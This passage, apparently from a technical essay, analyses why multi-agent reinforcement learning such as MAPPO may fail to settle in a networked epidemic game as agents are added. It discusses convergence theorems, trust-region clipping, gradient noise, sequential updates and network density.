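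A second result covers a whole range of games, produced by small changes to the payoffs of the rock–paper–scissors variant. In these games, no rule of this type always reaches even an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this holds for approximations in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. Random rules can avoid this problem, and Milionis and colleagues cite an uncoupled one that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria.

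These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they can't explain the MAPPO run. PPO learns from random samples, and its critic carries information over from earlier batches, so it falls outside the class that Milionis and colleagues studied. The theorems also don't show that the epidemic game is one of the bad games, only that some exist.

*An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) cites a proof by Mazumdar and colleagues that policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, can fail to converge in simple linear-quadratic games. In these games, the state changes linearly with the agents' actions and each agent's cost is a quadratic function. With only one agent, such problems are among the easiest in control theory. However, these games have continuous states and actions, so the result does not carry over directly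 to a game in which agents are either healthy or infected.

The most relevant negative result may concern mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in almost all games, such equilibria do not attract follow-the-regularised-leader methods, even from nearby. The 40 percent solution is a mixed equilibrium. If each agent had its own policy, individual agents might drift towards always or never taking precautions. That would not necessarily matter, because the population could still end up with a third of its agents always protected and prevalence near 1/6. Agents that share one policy network can't split into these two groups unless the network learns to treat different graphon indices differently.

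### Games in which learning does settle

Several classes of games do come with guarantees, but the guarantees differ in what converges.

| Type of game | Learning rule | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Potential game with finitely many actions | One agent at a time switches to a better action | The actions, to a Nash equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum game | Follow-the-regularised-leader | In general, only the average of past policies |
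| Two-player zero-sum game | Extra-gradient or optimistic mirror descent | The current policies, to a Nash equilibrium |
| Network game that is zero-sum between each pair of neighbours | Q-learning dynamics with a positive temperature | The current policies, to a softmax version of equilibrium |
| Monotone game | Specially designed algorithms, many of which need exact payoffs or gradients | The current policies, to a Nash equilibrium |

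In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. If agents take turns improving their own rewards, the potential rises each time. With finitely many combinations of actions, it can't rise forever, so the process stops when no agent can gain by changing its action alone. The simplest case is a game in which all agents share one reward, because that reward is the potential.

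Agents with a common interest can fail to settle if they all change their choices at once instead of taking turns. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. If one is on the left and the other on the right, and both switch at once to match, they swap sides and can go on swapping forever. Yang and Wang's claim that agents with identical interests keep the environment stationary is too strong, because each driver's best choice still changes whenever the other moves. A common interest only ensures that, when agents change one at a time, an improvement for one doesn't hurt the others.

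Zero-sum games have no such common function, and simple learning rules tend to cycle. Suppose one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take gradient steps of size 0.1, they spiral outwards, and their distance from equilibrium grows by 0.5 percent per step. In the extra-gradient method, both players take a trial step, work out the gradients there, and apply those gradients from where they started. They then spiral inwards, and the distance shrinks by 0.5 percent per step. Both players learn at the same time under either rule, so simultaneous learning does not by itself prevent convergence.

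A small penalty on distance from zero also lets the players settle. If each player's penalty is 0.1 times the square of its own number, each ordinary gradient step brings the pair 1.5 percent closer to equilibrium. With a penalty one twentieth as large, they spiral outwards again because the pull towards zero is too weak for steps of that size.

Like a positive temperature, the penalty changes what the agents aim for. Follow-the-regularised-leader, despite its name, regularises how players update their strategies and does not change their payoffs. "Regularised learning" can refer to either approach, which is why it can cycle forever in one theorem and converge in another.

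Leonte and colleagues describe a result of the second type for Q-learning dynamics, a continuous-time approximation of many Q-learners with softmax policies. When the game between each pair of neighbours is zero-sum, the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium at any positive temperature, on any network. In this equilibrium, each agent plays a softmax policy based on its expected rewards given what the others do. As the temperature falls to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. In other network games, convergence may require a higher temperature, depending on the payoffs and the network. The approximation leaves out sampling noise, and the games have no states that change over time, so the setting differs considerably from deep reinforcement learning on an epidemic.

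Monotone games are a broader class that includes these zero-sum network games. Let F_i(x) be the gradient of agent i's payoff with respect to its own strategy when the joint strategy is x. A game is monotone if, for any two joint strategies x and y,

Σ (F_i(x) − F_i(y)) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0

In words, when agents shift towards some actions, the overall incentive to go further in that direction weakens or stays the same. Many algorithms provably reach a Nash equilibrium under this condition, but Leonte and colleagues point out that many of them need each agent to know its full payoff function or that function's exact gradient. An agent learning from a few thousand noisy samples does not know either one.

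The simplified epidemic game has the same kind of incentive at the level of the whole population, because precautions become less worthwhile as more agents take them. This helps explain why slow learners would settle there. The full game could behave differently, because agents on most graphons differ in how exposed they are, and one agent's precautions early in the episode change the risks others face much later.

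## What goes wrong inside multi-agent PPO as agents are added?

Agents in the simplified epidemic game can settle if they change their policies slowly enough. Whether they settle under MAPPO therefore depends largely on how far each update moves their policies and how reliable its direction is, and adding agents can affect both.

### One update, step by step

Suppose 100 agents share one policy network and have just played a batch of episodes.

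Population size first affects the critic. A centralised critic may receive every agent's observation, so its input grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) lists this growth as a drawback of MADDPG, the early centralised-critic algorithm it introduced. In the epidemic game, 100 agents have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of healthy and infected, and each of the 4,950 pairs of agents may or may not be linked. The critic has to generalise from a tiny sample of these situations.

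Other agents also affect the advantage estimates, because the return after an action reflects their choices and luck as well as the agent's own.

MAPPO clips each agent's probability ratio separately, so a ratio of 1.2 is within the usual limit whether one agent has reached it or all 100 have.

Finally, MAPPO makes several passes over the batch, and the policies drift further from the data with each one. The clip limits this drift only loosely, because it removes an action's gradient only after the ratio has crossed the limit, and a large step or the optimiser's momentum can carry the ratio well past it (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*). With many agents, the data also becomes out of date because it shows how the other agents behaved before the update began.

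### Limiting the change in all policies together

PPO is a cheap approximation to trust-region methods, which allow a policy to change only as far as the old data can be trusted. The theorem behind them measures a policy change by its total variation distance, α. For a choice between two actions, α is simply the change in the probability of either one, so a move from 0.5 to 0.6 gives α = 0.1. The new policy's return is at least the return predicted from the old data, minus a penalty:

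4ξγα² / (1 − γ)²

Here ξ is the largest possible advantage, γ is the discount rate, and α is the largest change in the policy at any state. As α shrinks, the predicted gain falls in proportion to α but the penalty falls in proportion to α², so a small enough step in a direction with a positive predicted gain always improves the return.

The proof assumes that the environment stays fixed while the policy changes, which is false when other agents are learning. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, deal with this by replacing the old policies with the new ones one agent at a time. This splits the shift in any agent's environment into N parts, each caused by one agent's policy change, and α becomes the sum of the changes across all agents. They conclude that a team can keep improving despite non-stationarity if its policies change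 little in total. A simple way to ensure this is to limit each agent to 1/N of the total allowed change, so the clip range should depend on the number of agents.

The bound Sun and colleagues print is too weak to support this conclusion by itself. Its penalty, 2Nξγα/(1 − γ)², and the predicted gain both shrink in proportion to α. With ten agents and a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty is at least 990 times the largest possible gain, however small the step. But at one point the proof discards the size of each agent's policy change. Keeping it restores the single-agent formula, with α as the total policy change over all agents. Sun and colleagues do not state this version, but it supports their advice.

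Even the repaired bound is useful mainly as a guide to what to limit. At a discount rate of 0.99, it guarantees improvement only if the total change is below about 0.005, or 0.00005 per agent in a population of 100. At a discount rate of 1, as in Cui and Koeppl's run, the penalty is infinite.

The analysis also needs a shared reward, which the epidemic game has only if MAPPO trains every agent on the population's total return.

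### How clipped ratios multiply

The joint ratio is the probability of all agents' combined actions under the new policies, divided by the probability of the same actions under the old ones. Since agents choose independently given what they observe, the joint ratio is the product of their individual ratios.

| Agents | Joint ratio if every agent reaches 1.2 | Rise per agent that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
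|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8% |
| 27 | 137 | 0.68% |
| 100 | 83 million | 0.18% |

The middle column is a worst case because it assumes that every recorded action became more likely. Suppose instead that 100 agents each raise their probability of taking precautions from 0.5 to 0.6. Each recorded action then has a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the joint ratio typically lies between about 0.02 and 1. This is far less extreme than 83 million, but the population's combined behaviour has still moved far from the data.

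### What smaller clip ranges do in practice

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on cooperative StarCraft battles. With five agents, ratios spread further as the number of passes grew. A clip of 0.1 still let some ratios exceed 1.2, and with a clip of 0.3 they reached 1.6. The researchers then kept the clip at 0.1 and compared maps with different numbers of agents. The policy change summed over agents grew almost in proportion to team size.

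Small limits also performed better. A clip of 0.1 gave the best returns on all four maps in their main comparison, while clips of 0.5 and 1.0 soon left the agents stuck, especially in teams of 10 and 27. They recommend even smaller values for those larger teams, such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. With five and eight agents, 0.01 was too small for the policies to improve much.

These results support using a smaller clip with more agents, but they are weak evidence that the best clip falls as 1/N. The maps differ in their units and enemies as well as in team size, and the recommended values for 10 and 27 agents are the same. Sun and colleagues also tried clipping the joint ratio directly. This worked better than clipping each agent separately, even with 27 agents, and they suggest that dividing the allowed change evenly among agents may leave some of it unused.

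More passes can help. *JointPPO* (2024) reports final StarCraft win rates for a version of PPO that optimises the team's joint policy. With a clip of 0.05, going from 5 passes to 15 raised the win rate from 90.0 to 96.9 percent. With a clip of 0.2, five passes gave 73.1 percent, ten gave 91.3 and fifteen gave 88.1. But learning was slower with the tightest clip. With five passes, the win rate averaged over all of training was 46.8 percent at 0.05 and 64.6 percent at 0.15.

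Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the clip below 0.2 and warn that tuning practices from single-agent PPO often work badly with many agents. Both points count against the settings that Cui and Koeppl borrowed, which included a clip of 0.2.

### Does the rule fit a population that interacts weakly?

The 1/N rule may be too strict for the epidemic game. This argument follows from the game's rules and is not a published result.

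Sun and colleagues count each agent's policy change in full when they bound the shift in another agent's environment. This suits a small team, where one soldier's mistake can lose the battle. But in the epidemic game, one neighbour can change an agent's risk of infection in the next step by at most 0.8/N. If all 100 agents change their policies by the same amount, the direct effects of the other 99 add up to less than one full policy change. The effects build up as the infection spreads, but the total does not grow in proportion to N.

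When all agents share one network, the mean field can still shift by the full policy change, however large N is, because an update moves all their policies in much the same direction. For example, raising everyone's rate of precautions from 40 to 45 percent nearly halves prevalence whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

Now suppose that 100 agents have separate networks, and each moves its rate up or down by five percentage points at random. The average rate changes by only about half a point, and prevalence by about 0.7 points. Separate networks would help less if the agents all responded to the same infection level, because they would again tend to move together. But sharing one network removes the averaging altogether, because an error in its gradient becomes an error in every agent's behaviour.

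If this argument is right, a limit of 0.18 percent per agent is unnecessarily tight, but a limit suited to one learner can still be too loose. The right limit depends on how sharply the infection level responds when all agents change their behaviour together. This could be tested by finding the largest clip range at which populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents still settle. That range should keep shrinking as agents are added if the 1/N rule holds, but level off if the mean-field argument does.

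### Noise from other agents

Keeping PPO's steps small doesn't help if they point in the wrong direction. PPO estimates the direction from samples, which can become harder with more agents. In a proof by Lowe and colleagues, each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, initially with equal probability, and the team earns a reward only if everyone chooses 1. A single sample contains that reward with probability 0.5 to the power N, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the chance of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially as N grows.

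The other samples do not point in the wrong direction, however. They give a gradient of zero, so the learner simply stays where it is. The variance of the gradient even falls as agents are added, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, but the average gradient falls faster. (Their formal statement also rewards the team when everyone chooses 0. With that reward the true gradient at the starting point is zero, so no direction is right, and the result holds only for the game in the proof.)

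The example depends on a shared reward that agents almost never receive. In the epidemic game, each agent receives its own penalties at every step, so the exponential result does not apply. Agents can still face a milder problem if the critic predicts the population's total return, because each advantage then includes random variation from all 100 agents. If that variation is roughly independent across agents, the noise is about ten times that of one agent's return, while the effect of one precaution stays about the same size. A shared network averages over the actions of all 100 agents, but this only cancels the extra noise.

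If the critic predicts each agent's own return, the noise does not grow this way, and averaging over 100 agents makes the gradient about ten times less noisy, so extra agents would make learning easier. These estimates ignore swings in infection that affect all agents at once, but they show why it matters whose return Cui and Koeppl's critic predicted.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derive a more general bound for teams with a shared reward. They compare a critic that values everyone's combined action with one that values only the agent's own action and averages over what the others might do. Both are assumed to be exact. The combined-action critic adds variance to the gradient of at most

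(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest effect one agent's action can have on the return, measured as an advantage, and B limits how strongly an agent's policy responds to its parameters. The bound grows linearly with n because each extra agent adds the randomness of its own choices.

This seems to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who say that a centralised critic reduces variance because it is given the other agents' actions, but the two papers make different comparisons. The others' actions account for some of the noise in a sampled return, but an exact critic that has already averaged over them does not have that noise.

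The added variance need not grow with the number of agents. COMA, another algorithm with a centralised critic, subtracts the average value of the agent's possible actions while holding the others' actions fixed. Kuba, Wen and colleagues prove that this baseline removes n from the bound. They also derive the baseline that minimises the variance. When they added a practical version of that baseline to MAPPO, the variability of the gradient's size fell by 40 percent in a 27-agent StarCraft battle, and the win rate on one difficult map rose from zero to 90 percent.

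That is good evidence that noise alone can stop MAPPO from learning, because all the agents still learned at once and only the noise in their updates changed. However, the comparison used an unusual form of MAPPO without GAE, the standard way of smoothing advantages, so ordinary MAPPO might have gained less. Noise from a shared reward may also matter little in small teams. Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, gave two agents in the video game Space Invaders either their own rewards or the sum of both, and the choice made little difference to MAPPO or to independent learners.

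Noise and step size can also combine to stall learning, even with one agent. Beukman and colleagues found that PPO can stop improving when its policy changes too much between batches for the amount of data in each. The policy then keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it. Tightening the limit on policy changes let a stuck agent start learning again, while loosening it made a better agent's performance fall to the stuck agent's level.

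The same intervention would be informative for MAPPO, but smaller steps could help either by reducing noise in the policy or by reducing overshooting by the population. Collecting much more data per batch, while holding the size of policy changes fixed, would distinguish these explanations. Training should settle if noise were the problem, but if the agents were overshooting together, cleaner gradients would only make them overshoot more consistently.

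### What a centralised critic can repair

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used but that many later methods adopted its centralised critic. Lowe and colleagues justify this critic by observing that, given the full state and every agent's actions, the probabilities of the next state stay the same however the policies change. This does not require a shared reward, and MADDPG can give each agent a critic for its own return.

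But the critic's target still changes whenever the agents' policies do, because the value of an action depends on what everyone will do later. MAPPO's critic also lacks part of the protection that Lowe and colleagues describe, because it receives information about the state but not the agents' current actions.

A critic that sees more than each agent does helps most clearly when agents lack useful information that others have. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, Yu and colleagues measured average scores of 23.89 for MAPPO, which uses such a critic, and 24.00 for IPPO, which doesn't. With five players, the scores were 23.04 and 20.75, so the critic can evidently become more valuable as players are added. In the video game Pong, by contrast, both players see everything, and Lee and colleagues found that independent learners beat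 MAPPO.

The benefit of centralized critics does not always grow with the number of agents, though. Lowe and colleagues trained agents to spread out and cover a set of landmarks. With three agents, the average distance from the landmarks was 1.767 for MADDPG, which uses centralized critics, and 1.858 for the same method with independent critics. With six agents, the distances were 3.345 and 3.350, although MADDPG still had fewer collisions.

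Sun and colleagues argue that, once their critics have converged, IPPO and MAPPO have the same expected advantage for an agent's local state and action. The extra information given to MAPPO's critic can make it easier to train or change the noise, but it does not change the average direction of learning. In their experiments, the two methods performed similarly on four StarCraft maps.

A perfect critic would therefore not prevent overshooting in the epidemic game. When prevalence is below the threshold, the critic correctly estimates that precautions lower an agent's return. If every agent then cuts back sharply on precautions, infection rises and that estimate no longer holds. The overshoot happens because all the agents act on the same information before any of them can see the result.

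### Updating one agent at a time

Simultaneous changes can hurt even agents with a common interest, as with the two drivers on the narrow road. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number and both earn the product. Each number varies randomly around an average, initially −0.25 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so their expected reward is about −0.06. If the other stayed the same, the first agent would gain by raising its average and the second by lowering its own. But if both move by 1, the most the example's trust region allows, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to about −0.56.

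If the second agent waits for the first to move, it sees an average of 0.75 and raises its own to 1.25, which gives a reward of 0.94. Simultaneous updates would also have worked with smaller steps, since the reward rises if both agents move by less than 0.5. The problem in this example is therefore overshooting, and taking turns lets the agents make larger changes safely.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, HATRPO and HAPPO, the second of which is based on PPO. Both split a team's joint advantage into one part per agent. The first agent's part is the advantage of its own action, the second agent's part is the advantage of its action given the first agent's, and so on. The agents update in turn, each improving its own part while accounting for the updates already made. An agent can always leave its policy unchanged, so in theory the team's return never falls. Kuba,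 Chen and colleagues report that both algorithms beat MAPPO and IPPO on all the StarCraft and simulated robot tasks they tried. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later placed both in a broader family of methods with similar guarantees.

Updating agents one at a time becomes harder with 100 agents. The batch was collected before the earlier agents updated, so HAPPO reweights the data by the product of their probability ratios. For the last agent, that is a product of 99 ratios, which can be extremely large or small. Collecting new data after each agent's update would avoid this, but one round of updates would then require 100 batches.

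HAPPO also works best with separate policies, because changing a shared network changes every agent's policy at once. Kuba, Chen and colleagues show that sharing can also lower the reward a team achieves. In their example, a team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other. Separate policies can always achieve this, but ten agents with identical policies and no way to tell themselves apart succeed with probability at most 1/512. Sharing does much less harm in the epidemic game, where the outcome depends on roughly how many agents take precautions, not exactly which ones. If 100 agents each take precautions with probability 0.4, the share that do will usually be within five percentage points of the 40% target.

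HAPPO's guarantee requires a shared reward, so it does not cover agents who each minimise their own penalties. Taking turns might still help them. In the simplified game, suppose one agent at a time chooses between always and never protecting itself, and prevalence adjusts before the next agent chooses. Agents would start protecting themselves while prevalence was above one sixth and stop while it was below, until about a third of them were protected. No large group would switch at once, so the population would not swing between full protection and none.

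## Is it the number of agents or the number of neighbours that destabilises learning?

In the epidemic game each neighbour has very little influence, so adding agents should do less harm than it does in a small team. A well-known result seems to contradict this. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that learning in random games becomes less likely to reach a single stable outcome as players are added, and concluded that complex, unsettled behaviour is the norm in complicated games with many players. But every player in their games affects every other, so adding a player also gives each of the others another opponent. Separating the number of agents from the number of neighbours requires a network.

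### Random games with more and more players

Sanders and colleagues generate a game by drawing a random payoff for each player in every combination of actions, and these payoffs stay fixed while the players learn. One parameter sets how far the players' interests agree, from zero-sum through unrelated to identical. Each player keeps a score for every action, gradually forgets old results, and chooses by softmax over the scores. Players update the scores with exact expected payoffs, so there is no sampling noise. In continuous time, this rule has the same form as the Q-learning dynamics described earlier, with the rate of forgetting divided by the intensity of choice as the temperature.

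In simulated games with two to five players, each started from 500 random sets of strategies, the range of settings in which learning always reached the same fixed point shrank with each added player. Outside that range, competing players mostly behaved chaotically at low temperatures, and the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of up to 10²⁰ over time. Players with similar interests usually settled, but their final strategies depended on their initial ones.

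Simulation could not go much further, since a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. For larger games, Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary in the limit of many actions. When there are many players whose interests are unrelated or opposed, learning is stable only above a temperature of about

√(e(N − 1))

where N is the number of players and e is about 2.718. That gives 16 for 100 players. The square root has a simple explanation. Payoffs depend on the exact combination of actions, so a change in one opponent's strategy shifts a player's expected payoffs by a random amount that does not shrink as others join. With N − 1 such shifts, the total grows as √(N − 1).

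These temperatures mean little on their own, because they are relative to the differences between a player's expected payoffs. Those differences shrink as players are added, since each player averages over more combinations of opponents' actions, and Sanders and colleagues rescale to compensate. In the original payoff units, the threshold would fall from about 0.52 for two players with ten actions each to 0.03 for five players.

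Random payoffs also model epidemics poorly, because an agent's risk depends on how many of its neighbours are infected, not on which ones.

### A separate game on every link

Leonte and colleagues study network polymatrix games, in which every linked pair of agents plays a two-player game. An agent chooses one action for all its links, and its reward is the sum of its payoffs across them. Every link has the same two payoff tables, A for the agent at one end and B for the agent at the other. The agents follow Q-learning dynamics, and their policies provably converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature T satisfies

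T > δ · ρ(G)

The first factor, δ, measures how far linked agents' interests coincide. It is the largest factor by which the table A + Bᵀ, the sum of the two agents' payoffs for each pair of actions, can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game the payoffs cancel, so δ is zero and any positive temperature is enough.

The second factor depends only on the network. G is the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and ρ(G) is its spectral radius, or largest eigenvalue. If each agent holds a positive number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. It lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours.

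| Network of 101 agents | Largest number of neighbours | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Star (one hub linked to all the others) | 100 | 10 |
| All agents linked | 100 | 100 |

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated Q-learning on these three kinds of network and looked for the lowest temperature at which it converged. Adding agents did not change this temperature on the ring. The temperature rose in proportion to the number of agents when all were linked to one another, and more slowly on the star. So the spectral radius tracks this temperature better than either the number of agents or the largest number of neighbours does.

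The proof treats a softmax policy as a best response in a modified game, where each agent also earns a bonus for randomness, weighted by T. The bonus weakens an agent's incentive to move further towards any action, while links between agents can strengthen that incentive by at most δ · ρ(G). If the bonus has the larger effect, the modified game is strictly monotone, so it has a unique equilibrium and learning converges to it.

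The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and it also guarantees a unique equilibrium. For example, two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road have a large δ, and at low temperatures they have two good equilibria. Their game then fails the condition, but Q-learning dynamics can still settle on one side or the other.

### The Sato game with 150 agents

For an Erdős–Rényi network with link probability p, Leonte and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

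ρ(G) ≤ (N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) · ln(2N/ε)) + ⅔ · ln(2N/ε)

The leading term, (N − 1)p, is the expected number of neighbours. The other two allow for unusually dense draws. Multiplying the bound by δ gives a temperature that is high enough for almost every network. (Their main theorem, as printed, omits δ, but the lemma behind it includes it.)

One test case is the Sato game, a version of rock–paper–scissors in which one player gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.3 when they tie. The two players' payoffs sum to zero when one of them wins but to 0.2 when they tie, so δ = 0.2. With 150 agents and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is as follows.

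| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of neighbours | 7.45 | 111.75 |
| Allowance for random variation | 16.9 | 27.8 |
| Bound on the spectral radius | 24.3 | 139.6 |
| Sufficient temperature | 4.9 | 27.9 |

The two populations are the same size, but the denser one needs almost six times the temperature. If the expected number of neighbours stays at 7.45 while the population grows from 150 to a million, the sufficient temperature rises only from 4.9 to about 7.

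These temperatures are higher than necessary. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar condition with δ/2 in place of δ, which would lower them to about 2.4 and 14. In simulations by Leonte and colleagues, the Sato game on sparse networks converged at temperatures below 2.0 even with more than 150 agents, but at p = 0.75 it could fail to converge with as few as 25.

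The same pattern appeared in a game whose payoffs differed from link to link, a case the theorem does not cover. In simulations of 200 agents in five communities, some more tightly linked than others, agents in the sparser communities settled at lower temperatures. Part of a population can therefore be stable while the rest is still changing.

### Step size again

The theorem describes learning in continuous time, but the simulations used a step size of 0.1, so each update moved an action's estimated value a tenth of the way to its latest reward. Leonte and colleagues treat the step size as a rescaling of time, which is exact only for infinitely small steps.

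A calculation not in their paper suggests the difference is large. In the Sato game, choosing all three actions equally often is an equilibrium at every temperature. For a typical network of each kind, the table shows the temperature below which small departures from this equilibrium grow.

| Agents | p | Typical spectral radius | Threshold in continuous time | Threshold with steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
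| 150 | 0.05 | 8.4 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 112 | 3.7 | 17 |

At a temperature of 2.0 and a step size of 0.1, the equilibrium is stable in the sparse population of 150 agents but unstable in the dense population of 25, which fits the simulations. With small enough steps, it would be stable in both. The game is nearly zero-sum, so the agents tend to circle the equilibrium, and large steps carry them further out on each turn.

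Both thresholds are proportional to the spectral radius, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks still holds. But much of the instability in the simulations seems to come from overshooting, and agents could reduce it by taking smaller steps instead of behaving more randomly.

### What a high temperature costs

Raising the temperature makes learning more stable partly because it makes agents respond less to their rewards. Suppose one action earns an agent 1 more than the other. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a softmax policy almost never chooses the worse action. At 4.9 it chooses the worse action 45 percent of the time, and at 28, 49 percent. Agents that converge at these higher temperatures are therefore choosing almost at random.

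In their 2024 paper, Hussain and colleagues calculate how much an agent can gain by deviating from a quantal response equilibrium. The maximum gain is the agent's temperature, T, multiplied by a term that depends on how unevenly it chooses its actions. With two actions, the gain is at most about 0.28T. They use this result to design a procedure for choosing temperatures, aiming to bring agents closer to a Nash equilibrium while keeping learning stable.

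Raising the temperature can move the equilibrium away from the Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't happen in the Sato game. If everyone chooses all three actions equally often, every action earns the same, so this is both a Nash equilibrium and a quantal response equilibrium. A higher temperature makes it easier to reach without moving it. The same is true of the Shapley game, another of the three games that Leonte and colleagues simulated. In the epidemic game, however, the equilibrium requires a particular rate of precautions, and a very high temperature would push that rate towards one half whatever the infection level.

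### Links that weigh 1/N

A polymatrix game counts every link in full, so an agent with 100 neighbours has ten times as much at stake as an agent with ten. In Cui and Koeppl's games, each neighbour contributes only 1/N to the neighbourhood mean field. The closest equivalent in a polymatrix game is to divide every payoff by N, which also divides δ by N. The condition becomes

T > δ · ρ(G)/N

On an Erdős–Rényi network, ρ(G)/N approaches p as the population grows. On the other two graphons, it approaches the graphon's largest eigenvalue, which is about 0.41 for uniform attachment and 0.77 for ranked attachment. The table applies the same high-probability bound to the Sato game at p = 0.75.

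| Agents | Sufficient temperature, full links | Sufficient temperature, links weighted by 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.1 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 27.9 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 164 | 0.16 |
| Limit | No finite value | 0.15 |

With weighted links, a larger population needs a slightly lower temperature, because random variation in the number of neighbours averages out.

In the Sato game, the two columns describe the same behaviour in different units, since dividing both payoffs and temperature by N leaves a softmax policy unchanged. The weighting matters when other parts of the game have a fixed scale. In the epidemic game, the penalty for taking a precaution is 0.5 whatever the population size. If infected neighbours counted in full, the risk of infection would soon far exceed that penalty as the population grew. With weights of 1/N, the infected mass around an agent stays between 0 and 1, so the balance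 between risk and penalty need not change.

Population size alone therefore does not seem to have made the MAPPO run fail through this mechanism. This is inferred, not proved, for that run, because the analysis by Leonte and colleagues covers Q-learning dynamics in repeated matrix games without states, not PPO in an epidemic. More agents could still cause trouble in other ways, such as by adding noise to a shared return.

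### Infinitely many agents can still be chaotic

A population can be unstable even when each agent has little influence. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study an infinite population that chooses between two options, such as two roads that each get slower as more agents use them. No single agent affects the travel times. This is a potential game, so agents would settle if they improved their choices one at a time. Instead, they all update together, each shifting probability towards the faster road.

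If all agents start alike and learn at the same rate, the share x on the first road changes each round to

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the equilibrium share and a measures how strongly the population reacts. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b). When b = 0.6, deviations shrink if a is below about 8.3. Above that, the population overshoots by more each time.

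Population size affects stability only through a, which is the product of the population size, the rate at which costs rise with traffic, and a term that increases with the learning rate. If costs depend on the number of drivers, a population ten times as large has to learn roughly ten times as slowly to stay stable. If costs depend on the share of drivers, as when each driver has a weight of 1/N, population size cancels out.

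Bielawski and colleagues prove that sufficiently fast learning leads to chaos whenever the two roads have different cost functions, even if agents differ in their learning rates and starting strategies. The share of agents on each road, averaged over time, still converges to its equilibrium value. But the average cost per agent is higher than at equilibrium, because more agents bear a road's cost on the days when it is crowded.

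### Density in the epidemic game

Density can matter in the epidemic game even when population size doesn't, as in the simplified version with an infinite Erdős–Rényi population and one constant rate of precautions. There, an agent does equally well with or without precautions when the infected mass around it is 1/12. At density p, this mass is p times the prevalence. The table gives the equilibrium at four densities and the long-run prevalence if everyone then raises their rate of precautions by five percentage points.

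| Density p | Equilibrium rate of precautions | Equilibrium prevalence | Prevalence after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

At densities below one third, precautions are never worthwhile in the long run, even if nobody takes them. Each agent's best response is therefore the same whatever the others do, so there is no mixed equilibrium to cycle around. At higher densities the equilibrium is mixed and becomes more sensitive as density rises. At p = 0.75 the extra caution eventually eliminates the infection, after which every agent should stop taking precautions.

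None of these figures depends on N. If this calculation carries over to the full game, knowing which graphon generated the networks in the MAPPO run would be more useful than knowing how many agents took part.

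## What does drawing a new network every episode add to the difficulty?

Redrawing the network makes every episode different, but it does not make learning non-stationary. An agent's expected return is an average over the networks it might be placed in:

J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Σ P(H) · J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; H)

Here P(H) is the probability of drawing network H, and the last term is the agent's expected return on that network. Training changes the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, as it would on a fixed network, but it never changes P(H). If the other agents' policies were frozen, the agent would have an unchanging target, the policy with the best average return over all networks.

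That target can still be harder to reach than the best policy for a single network, because the agent can't see which network it is in, its returns vary with the network drawn, and the same policy has to work on every network.

### What the graphon index leaves out

Cui and Koeppl's agents see their graphon index but not their links, so they don't know how many neighbours they have or how many of those are infected. Under uniform attachment, the index is a good substitute for the number of neighbours, accounting for about 92 percent of its variance in a population of 100. On an Erdős–Rényi network, the index gives no information about an agent's links.

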